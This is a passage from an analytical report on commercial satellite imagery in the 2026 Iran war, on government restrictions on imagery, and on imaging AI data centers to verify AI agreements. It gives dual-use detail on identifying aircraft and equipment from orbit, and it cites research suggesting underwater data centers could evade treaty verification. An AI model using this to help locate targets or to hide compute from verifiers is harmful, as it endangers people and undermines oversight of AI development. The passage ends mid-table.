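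The posts drew attention mostly because of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The table combines accounts from Duveiller, Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran’s use of commercial satellite photos* (2026), a letter to the Pentagon by the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), and a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026).

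| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | MizarVision posts an image showing dozens of American aircraft at the base |
| March 1 | An Iranian attack fatally wounds an American soldier there |
| March 13 to 15 | A satellite controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards photographs the base each day |
| March 14 | President Trump confirms that Iran has hit American planes there; five refueling aircraft are damaged |
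| March 27 | Missiles and drones wound at least 12 Americans, damage at least five refueling aircraft and destroy an E-3 radar plane |

In its posts, MizarVision had identified seven E-3s and more than a dozen refueling aircraft at the base. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, pointed out in the letter that Iran later hit the same types of aircraft.

### Whether Iran used the posts

That sequence doesn't by itself show that the posted pictures led to the strike, because an attacker would want to hit those aircraft anyway. The E-3 directs air operations over a large area, and the United States had only 16 before the strike. Refueling planes let other aircraft stay in the air longer.

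Iran also had other ways to find them. Leaked Iranian military documents show that the Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese satellite called TEE-01B. Its resolution is about half a meter, ten times finer than their best previous satellite's. Timestamped lists of coordinates in the documents show that the satellite photographed bases before and after strikes. The documents are much stronger evidence than anything published about MizarVision, because they connect particular images to the people who planned the attacks.

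The timing also favors TEE-01B. By March 27, the picture MizarVision had posted on the eve of the war was four weeks old. It could show where E-3s usually parked, but not whether one was parked there that day. But MizarVision posted newer images of the base during March, so the timing does not rule out the company's images.

According to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, ABC News reported in April that US defense intelligence officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's labeled images to plan missile and drone strikes. So far the public has no evidence of this beyond the officials' word. The same month, the Wall Street Journal could not determine whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery, and the Post found American officials and intelligence experts divided over whether tools like MizarVision's were a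 real threat. Duveiller treats Iran's use of satellite images as established but says only that MizarVision's posts may have contributed.

The State Department imposed sanctions on May 8. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) names three Chinese companies and describes their conduct differently:

- Earth Eye, which sold TEE-01B, "provided satellite imagery to Iran".
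- Chang Guang, which operates China's large Jilin-1 constellation, collected images of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests.
- MizarVision "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity".

The department acted against MizarVision under a provision meant for those who give Iran services or other help with weapons, but it did not accuse the company of sending anything to Iran or link it to any particular strike. The government may have unreleased evidence, but on the public record, the company's offense was publication. A foreign research group that posted labeled images of American bases during a war would have done much the same thing.

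China's foreign ministry called the sanctions illicit and said it always asks Chinese companies to follow the law, according to its transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 11, 2026*. Trump still visited Beijing that week. He later said Xi Jinping had promised him there that neither China nor its companies would give or sell weapons to Iran, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026) records.

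Later disclosures strengthened the case that Iran used Chinese commercial images, but not the case against MizarVision. In August the US State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast with Sanctions Targeting Iran's Military Activities* (2026) accused an Iranian firm, Dadenegar, of using such images for some of its targeting and damage assessment work. It did not say who supplied them. In September American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before a strike on July 17 that killed three American soldiers at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. They would not name the firms. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* reports this, along with the White House's response that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets.

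That is hard to reconcile with the State Department's claim in May that satellite images were enabling Iranian strikes. Politics may have influenced both statements. The department was justifying sanctions, and the White House was two weeks from a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

An accurate strike on a useful building does not necessarily depend on satellite imagery. In a Bellingcat investigation, *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) found that Google Maps labeled the headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iran destroyed. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. Experts told Vandermeersch that this information could have helped Iran, but that Iran also had other sources. Those sources reportedly included Russian intelligence and people watching the bases. Better guidance may also explain part of Iran's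 accuracy. Duveiller notes that some experts credit China's BeiDou navigation system for the improvement since the June 2025 war.

### Where the pictures came from

A MizarVision representative told the South China Morning Post that the company got its satellite images from both Western and Chinese commercial sources, but declined to give the source of any particular image.

Hu Bo, who directs a research group at Peking University that monitors the South China Sea, said on February 27 that he was "100% sure" the images of American forces had not come from Chinese satellites. Pekingnology, the newsletter that interviewed him, gives two reasons for his certainty. First, an image's time and viewing angle show roughly where the satellite was, and the orbits of most satellites are public, so an analyst can check which ones were in the right place. Second, he thought the images were sharper than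 Chinese satellites could produce.

In his letter, Moolenaar accepts Hu's conclusion and also claims a "high likelihood" that the European company Airbus provided images to MizarVision. An expert working with the committee simulated the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and checked, for each moment, whether a satellite was in position, its camera could point at Prince Sultan Air Base, and there was enough daylight. At least one satellite met all three conditions during a window of about ten hours each day.

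This is weak evidence. Prince Sultan Air Base gets about eleven and a half hours of daylight in late February, so the simulation would have made Airbus a suspect for nearly any daytime photograph. The simulation also covered only Airbus. The letter rules out the American company Planet partly because Planet denied that the images were its own, but Airbus has denied the allegation too, telling Defense One that the letter contained "many inaccuracies" and that the company complied with all sanctions and export controls.

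The argument from sharpness also has a problem. The letter asserts that Chinese satellites cannot currently show individual vehicles and crisp shadows, but TEE-01B is Chinese-built and has a resolution of about half a meter. Hu's argument from orbits does not have this problem, and other analysts could repeat it.

The pictures probably came from several sources. The Post reported that some appeared to be from Vantor and Airbus. Vantor said it sold no imagery to Chinese entities, but others can still get a company's images through a reseller or by copying them from a publication. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, understood that MizarVision bought many of its images from the Jilin-1 constellation. Until someone matches specific posts to specific satellites, any one picture could have come from Western satellites, Chinese satellites or both.

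### From wartime targeting to arms control

This case arguably has little bearing on arms control. The posts showed aircraft, which can leave within hours, during a war in which Iran already had strong reasons to strike. Arms control analysts look for things like silos, which take years to build and will still be there a month later, so publication can wait. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center, told the Columbia Journalism Review that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". Such a delay would have made the posts about Prince Sultan much less useful to an attacker, but would have done almost no harm to Eveleth's work on Yumen.

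MizarVision was publishing to advertise, not to check anyone's compliance. A group that publishes to support an agreement can leave out coordinates, blur irrelevant details and give the other government time to respond.

The other answer is that peace and war are harder to separate than this suggests. MizarVision's first posts appeared before the war, at least one of them only a day before. Analysts who publish during a crisis will not know whether war will begin the next day. The techniques are also the same. Counting aircraft by type at known bases is what Morić and Korda want radar satellites and detectors to do for nuclear bombers, and a table of bombers by base can be used as evidence of compliance in peacetime and as a list of targets once war starts.

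Delaying publication still leaves an attacker some useful information. An old picture shows where the fuel is, how the shelters are arranged and where crews usually park.

The posts also offer a small test of two hopeful ideas about publicity. Early and Gartzke argue that exposing a military buildup discourages attack by removing surprise, but these posts exposed an American buildup, and the United States and Israel attacked the next day. The second idea is that publication helps the side being watched by warning it that its forces are visible. Asked about adversaries passing intelligence to Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around". But a state may know that its forces are exposed and still have nowhere better to put them. The E-3 was lost a month after the labeled pictures of its base appeared, and almost two weeks after Iran had hit other planes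 there.

On balance, the argument for withholding findings applies more to mobile forces than to arms control in general. There is good reason to delay or withhold recent images of bombers and mobile launchers during a crisis, but almost none to keep quiet about a new silo field. The hardest cases are in between. For example, a map of a mobile missile brigade's garrisons and practice areas helps analysts estimate the size of the force in peacetime, but it could also help an enemy hunt the force in war.

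### Evidence that is still missing

The United States may already be able to judge how much MizarVision's posts helped Iran choose targets, because its military knows where Iranian missiles landed and where each aircraft was parked at the time. Suppose a plane left its parking space after MizarVision posted a picture of it, TEE-01B then photographed the empty space, and Iran struck the space anyway. That would suggest Iran's planners were working from the post. A strike that repeated one of MizarVision's mistakes would be even better evidence. If its software had labeled a warehouse as a command post and Iran fired a ballistic missile at the warehouse, coincidence would be unlikely. Several such cases would be convincing, and their absence across dozens of strikes would suggest that the posts added little.

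The most useful records on the silos would be China's own, but they are unlikely to be released. The next most useful are American intelligence reports from 2020 and 2021, which would show when the agencies first noticed each silo field, what they thought it was, and whether their forecasts of China's arsenal changed after June 30, 2021.

A general answer would need many more cases, including unremarkable ones. Researchers could list every weapons site that outside analysts revealed over, say, twenty years, and use declassified files, as Carnegie and Carson did, to match each with a similar site that an intelligence agency knew about but kept secret. They would then compare whether the owners explained the site, hid it better, stopped work or built more over the next two years. The matching would be imperfect, because governments tend to keep quiet about cases where they expect publicity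 to do harm.

The survey experiments would be easier to extend. Researchers could present similar scenarios to legislators, their staff and retired officers, who are closer to real decisions than the general public, and question them again a few weeks later. If the effect of an image had faded by then, fears that publicity traps leaders would look exaggerated, at least for crises that last longer than a few days.

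## Who can cut off the imagery

The US government probably has more power than any other to cut off commercial satellite images, because several of the leading companies are American and depend on its contracts. In 2026 some of those companies withheld images of much of the Middle East for months, apparently without a legal order.

### Licenses, purchases and pressure

An American company needs a license from the Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite, and the license can limit what the company sells. A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. The government kept the limit at a resolution of 2 m for about two decades, then changed it to 40 cm in 2020, after foreign satellites had improved.

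Licenses also give the government "shutter control", the power to order a company to stop photographing an area, or to stop releasing images of it, when concerns about national security are heightened. The department's 2020 rules exempt satellites whose images are no better than those on sale abroad, since an order would only send customers to foreign sellers. The government is not publicly known to have used this power before 2026.

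The government can also cut off access to images by buying them. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, it paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. Critics called this "checkbook shutter control". It would be much harder now, because the government would have to buy the rights from many companies in several countries.

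A government that is a satellite company's main customer may be able to cut off imagery just by asking. MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that some satellite companies get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defense and intelligence agencies.

### Ukraine in March 2025

A government that buys images for an ally can cut off the ally's access to them. Ukraine received many of its commercial images through an American government program that Maxar (now Vantor) helped run. On March 7, 2025, a week after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, Maxar confirmed that the American government had suspended Ukraine's accounts. Access returned within days, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

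The suspension was part of a wider halt in American support for Ukraine and had nothing to do with protecting American troops. Ukraine still had other suppliers, including ICEYE, which provided radar images under a deal that a Ukrainian charity had financed in 2022.

### The Middle East in 2026

On March 6, 2026, six days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of parts of the Middle East by 96 hours. It soon extended the delay to 14 days. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to keep adversaries from using the images as "tactical leverage", according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). On April 4 it announced that, at the US government's request, it would indefinitely withhold images of the region, including those it had taken since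 March 9.

Vantor limited who could obtain images of the conflict but denied that the government had asked it to. A third company, Satellogic, put Iran on a list of places that require extra checks on customers and restricted general sales, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*.

In early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9. Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that the images show damage at almost 800 Iranian military sites. Planet had therefore continued to photograph the region, and the public got the images up to four months late. An order to stop taking pictures would have left a permanent gap in the record.

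### What is still restricted

American attacks on Iran resumed on July 7, days after Planet restored the images. Two days later MigNews reported blank areas as far away as Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. But Planet was releasing some new images of the region, including one from July 19 used in *Oil spill from shadow fleet tanker spreading off Oman, satellite images show* (Cartier and Saul, 2026). There is no complete public list of what the companies have withheld since July 7.

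The clearest evidence from the autumn comes from Apollo Mapping, a reseller. The company told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, dated October 6, that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. It invited them to email the area they wanted so it could check.

Reports from November and December don't establish a new wave of restrictions, though they read as if there were one. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarizes a New York Times video that describes limits across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) later gave similar accounts. None of the three gives a date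 for a new restriction or cites a legal order. Most likely the existing restrictions shrank around September but never fully ended, and they still cover parts of the region.

| Who | Reported restriction | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Images of parts of the Middle East, with some releases approved case by case | A request from the US government |
| Vantor | Limits on who can obtain images of conflict areas | Its own policy |
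| Satellogic | Extra checks and limited sales for Iran, as of May | No published order |
| European Union | A 24-hour delay for part of the Gulf of Oman, with no end date | A published decision of July 13 |

No American company has publicly cited a shutter-control order. If there is no order, customers have no published boundaries, no expiry date and nothing to challenge in court.

### Protecting forces and hiding damage

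The government says Iran could use the images to target American forces. That is a good reason to delay new images of air bases, but it does not obviously apply to Gaza or to months-old images.

Withholding the images probably did less to protect American forces than the government hoped, since Iran's Revolutionary Guards controlled a Chinese satellite. NEWSru.co.il quotes Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that China could easily supply pictures of the same places. The restrictions may still have helped, because several suppliers give an attacker more recent pictures than one satellite can, and Iran's allies may have had no satellite at all.

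The restrictions also covered images that embarrassed the government. On February 28 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. News organizations used satellite images and video to conclude that an American Tomahawk was probably responsible, and GIJN says a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. Other images showed more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. Such images give the government a conflict of interest, though they don't prove that it asked for restrictions to hide the damage.

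Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said a two-week delay mainly limited how certain investigators could be while events were still developing. Other work needs sharp images, even if they arrive late. In 2023 researchers built a tool to monitor destruction in Gaza using free European images and sharper American ones. Without the sharper images, they struggle to identify what kind of building was destroyed or which weapon hit it. Abdel-Ghani says the limits hinder other work, including checks on the safety of refugee camps and monitoring of Iran's nuclear program.

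### What filled the gap

Energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organizations turned to European suppliers such as Airbus and Italy's e-GEOS. Free Sentinel images were also available. In May, Antoine Rostand, president of the French company Kayrros, told SpaceNews that the European Union's Copernicus program, which provides them, was operating "with no restrictions".

Iranian state-affiliated media had published sharp images of damaged American bases, which nobody could take on trust. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post worked out the locations of 128 images and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2. The Post documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels are too coarse to identify most equipment, but they can show whether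 a large building has burned down. Arms control analysts could use the same method to check sharp images from a government they distrust.

Even free images can be restricted. On May 26 the United States asked the European Union to delay the release of images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The Union agreed seven weeks later, in the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The stated aim was to stop other states or armed groups from using the images to threaten European or allied interests. Internetua's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that all 27 foreign ministers approved the delay and these images normally appear within a few hours.

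Al Arabiya English's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) describes the zone as the Gulf region where strikes were taking place. The coordinates in the decision outline a much smaller area, roughly 105,000 square kilometers of open sea off Oman, with no land. The United States was blockading Iran at the time, so the delay was probably meant to hide ships. A ship at 20 knots covers almost 900 km in a day, about twice the width of the zone, so a day-old position is of little use for targeting.

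There may have been an earlier restriction of this kind. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes Sentinel-2 images that seemed to change within 48 hours of release, though the European Commission replied that images of the area were "still accessible".

Radar companies and Chinese suppliers are only a partial substitute. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 cm, but a government controls what they image. China's Jilin-1 constellation could replace many American images, but American sanctions on its operator, Chang Guang, make it risky or illegal for American groups to buy from it. A Chinese company is also unlikely to sell outsiders good pictures of China's missile bases.

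### Whether monitoring would survive a crisis

The effect of restricting imagery on arms control depends on how quickly the evidence disappears. The table compares two delays with a complete loss of sharp images, which would leave analysts with only Sentinel-2.

| Task | 24-hour delay | 14-day delay | Only Sentinel-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a new silo field | Almost no effect | Little effect | Possible; a dome like those at Yumen covers about 41 pixels |
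| Detecting a missile being loaded, which takes about 12 hours | A day late | Two weeks late | Very unlikely |
| Counting bombers by type at a known base | A day late | Two weeks late | Unreliable; a B-52's wingspan is five or six pixels |
| Checking whether launchers have left their base | A day late | Probably too late to matter | Not possible |

Outside analysts could therefore keep monitoring slow construction under most restrictions, if necessary with Sentinel-2 alone, as Rod Lee did at Hanggin Banner. But they could not count on being able to show the public during a crisis that a rival was not preparing to attack. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a 14-day delay would have held back every image taken during the crisis until it was over.

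Critics who fear that public images will expose retaliatory forces may welcome such restrictions, but the protection is uneven. Washington can restrain American companies more easily than Chinese ones, and it can release its own pictures of a rival while asking companies to withhold pictures of American forces. The 2026 restrictions are strong evidence that governments still decide what matters, at least in wartime.

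### Ways to protect access

Analysts could buy from companies in several countries. If three suppliers each withheld images in half of all crises and decided independently, all three would withhold them in only one crisis in eight. But the European Union's delay shows that these decisions are not independent, because one government can ask others to hold back images too. Analysts would need suppliers whose governments are not all allies, and enough money to have contracts with all of them in place before a crisis starts.

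States that have tried to secure their own supply have found it difficult. Kelevitch argues that Gulf states are replacing dependence on Washington with dependence on others. The Emirates control their radar satellites but built them with Finland's ICEYE. Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact in August with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites, but Pakistan launches its own from China. Germany has bought exclusive use of satellites whose data is stored in Europe, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). If those satellites operate under an American license, Washington could still restrict them.

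An international archive would preserve images even when it could not provide them immediately. In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that would begin by analyzing other countries' images and eventually launch its own satellites. A United Nations expert group found the idea feasible, but neither superpower supported it.

A smaller version could be an archive that holds sealed copies of commercial images outside the supplier's country and opens them after a fixed delay. On the day they take an image, companies could publish its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Altering the image later would change the code and expose the tampering, but the code would not reveal an image faked before it was computed. The archive would need steady funding, and licensing governments would have to let companies deposit images that they could not yet sell.

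The usual treaty promise not to interfere with national technical means protects each side's satellites from the other, but it does not stop a government from asking its own companies to withhold images. Morić and Korda's plan leaves the same gap. A new treaty clause could go further by listing the missile fields and bomber bases that companies must remain free to photograph and setting a maximum delay for releasing the images. Governments would almost certainly insist on an exception for war, so the clause should require them to publish the area, reason and end date of any restriction. The European decision already gives the area and reason.

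The US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Such regulation could give officials more control over what those companies sell.

Informal government requests to withhold images would be the hardest breach to detect, since they may leave no public record. A treaty commission could test for them by regularly ordering images of the listed sites from several companies. A single refusal might have a commercial explanation, but if every company in one country refused to supply images of the same site in the same week, that country's government would have to explain why.

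## What satellite images show about AI data centers

Large AI data centers are more like missile silos than mobile launchers. They stay in one place and usually take more than a year to build, so a two-week delay in releasing images would matter little to an analyst. Their owners also tend to announce them. But satellite images don't show the chips inside, which determine what a data center can do, and most proposed AI agreements depend on controlling chips.

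### Telling a data center from a warehouse

In satellite images, the equipment outside a data center is more distinctive than the main hall, which looks much like a warehouse. *Methodology*, which explains how the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI compiles its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A factory may have a substation and a refrigerated warehouse will have cooling units, but few buildings need all three features on this scale.

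The table adds details from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of what optical images can show about these sites.

| Feature | What it looks like from above | How to tell it apart | Pixel width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Bare ground, then a large building | Looks the same for a warehouse | 10 m |
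| Data hall | The largest building around, with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse has trucks and loading areas along its edges | 50 cm |
| Substation | A gray lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | A switchyard, which only reroutes power, has no transformers | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Thin boxes in a regular row beside the hall | No fans on top, unlike chillers | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines | Larger units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | Bigger than backup generators | 50 cm |
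| Cooling towers | Blocks topped with a few large, round fans | Fans several meters wide | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes with a grid of small fans | More and smaller fans than a cooling tower | Under 30 cm to see the fans clearly |

The last row is at or beyond the limit of the imagery that satellite companies now sell, so Epoch AI also uses sharper pictures from aircraft. These are easy to get in the United States but not in a country that closes its airspace to foreign surveys.

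Most of these descriptions are based on American sites run by leading AI companies, and sites elsewhere can look different. In the United Arab Emirates and China, the substation is often inside a building. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in every country.

### What companies announced and what the images showed

The Federation's study covers two cases. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not independent checks on each other.

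In the first case, the company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement supported this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line that turned out to be a new road.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from April 3, May 28 and June 10 all showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study.

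Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising the first phase for December 2026. The images fit the later date much better.

Early images of Ajman would have given an analyst no particular reason to suspect a data center. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, near a power station and a housing development.

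According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its first large data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

The photographs that revealed the extra turbines came from a specially commissioned flight, though according to the study, a satellite could also have detected them. The October count is good evidence that xAI was within its limit that day, but it does not show how many turbines were running.

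The study also estimated the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one substation would have a capacity of 150 MW. Another was about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW and matched the utility's plans. But the utility had published those plans months before the image was taken, so the example illustrates the method without really testing it.

Both sites were public knowledge before the study began. The Federation does not think optical images are well suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic and nearby power equipment may belong to someone else.

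### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center gives a rough idea of how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI uses this to estimate computing capacity in six steps:

1. Find the site. Researchers start with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. If they know only the county, they search it by eye. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data center they knew in Indiana.
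2. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans.
3. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a small allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw.
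5. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For many chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own rating by 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 W then needs 1,740 W, and 100 MW would run about 57,000 of them.
6. Convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match its peak performance.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW based on the number and size of the fans. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling using standard conversions.

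Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's peak power draw is 1.2 times its IT power. Cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the site's total power, so the building's IT power is probably between 175 and 211 MW. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

According to Epoch AI, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Omaha, that would mean a range of 169 to 332 MW. Product specifications suggest that a single cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but the model's results have been between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values. Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same values, so the model may be less accurate for new sites.

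The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was obviously too much for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The method also fails on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

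Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where possible. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites on August 4, 2026. Epoch AI reported 86 sites by September 16, with an estimated 44 percent of global capacity. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, and Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

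Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that the database currently covers between 30 and 79 percent of the world's AI computing. It leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and many sites under 100 MW.

Most of the sites came from public sources, so this share doesn't measure what satellites can find. Images have revealed a few others near sites that researchers were already looking for. While looking for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

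Even American sites are hard to list completely. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Guidi, Dominici and colleagues combined existing databases into a list of 403 very large data centers and checked it against satellite images. They estimate that the data centers on their list use 56 to 82 percent of the electricity consumed by all such sites in the United States.

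China is less well covered than the United States, but it is hard to say by how much because Epoch AI describes its database as mostly American and gives no separate share for China. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make the list more balanced. Permits often reveal an American site's address, power supply and number of generators, but they are harder to find in many other countries.

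Chip sales data doesn't show which data centers hold the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips had no identified corporate owner. About 1.1 million of those were attributed to China. Even when the owner is known, it may have many buildings where the chips could be.

### Whether a data center is running

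The Federation's study concludes that optical images are better for following construction than for showing whether a finished data center is in use, because little changes outside after construction ends. Sharp images can sometimes reveal more than this, as in Epoch AI's work on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site building by building. In June 2025, colored streaks appeared on some of the fans at Building 1. Such streaks appear only when a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. In March 2026, water vapor seemed to be visible above the same building's towers. Building 4 had no visible vapor and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. By August, a third building was running, and Epoch AI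 estimated the site's IT power at 170 MW.

These signs show that the cooling is on, but not how many of the racks inside are full. Epoch AI adjusted its estimates using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding district.

Thermal images could in principle show activity more directly. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its 3.5 m images can reveal which chillers and substations are active, and can show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. Its example is an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu says distinguishes active parts of the site from dormant ones.

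SatVu is selling these infrared images to investors, but one image is not enough to show how often they would correctly indicate that a data center has started operating. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is also doubtful, since clouds block infrared. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. They are more useful for checking a known site than for finding a new one.

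Independent researchers have mostly discussed what thermal images might show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature stays nearly constant all day, because the chips inside run and need cooling around the clock. Bitcoin mines and some factories also run day and night, so a steady temperature would only narrow the search. Landsat's free thermal images have 100 m pixels, so the whole Ajman data center would fill only about ten.

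Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought infrared especially promising for finding concealed data centers because their heat is difficult to mask. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), however, suggests that an underwater cluster of 150 to 200 MW could release its heat deep in the sea, where it would disperse before producing a clear signal at the surface. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but the plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharged the water at the surface.

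The best independent measurement of a data center's activity from space used air pollution instead of heat. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a newer Memphis data center owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, across the state line in Mississippi. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States hourly, with pixels about 2 km by 4.5 km.

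A plume can be too faint to see in a single image at that scale. Gauld and colleagues therefore rotated the cloud-free images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. When they tested the method on seven American power plants with their own emissions monitors, it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected for this.

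Satellite images first showed a plume in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged about 870 kg an hour, roughly 19 times the amount expected from the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi had permitted. The company was still relying mainly on temporary turbines, most of which lacked the pollution controls planned for the permanent ones. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests some turbines stood idle at first.

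This is strong evidence about one power plant, but the method would miss many others. It could not have detected turbines emitting at the permitted level, and a data center that runs on grid power has no plume of its own.

### Searching for sites that nobody has announced

No one seems to have published a test of a detector that searches a large area for data centers. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual" because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

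The closest thing to a test used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. These results are little help in estimating how many hospitals and factories it would mislabel as data centers across a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold is based on this analysis alone.

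They give a good physical reason to expect detection to become harder at about that size:

| Facility | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
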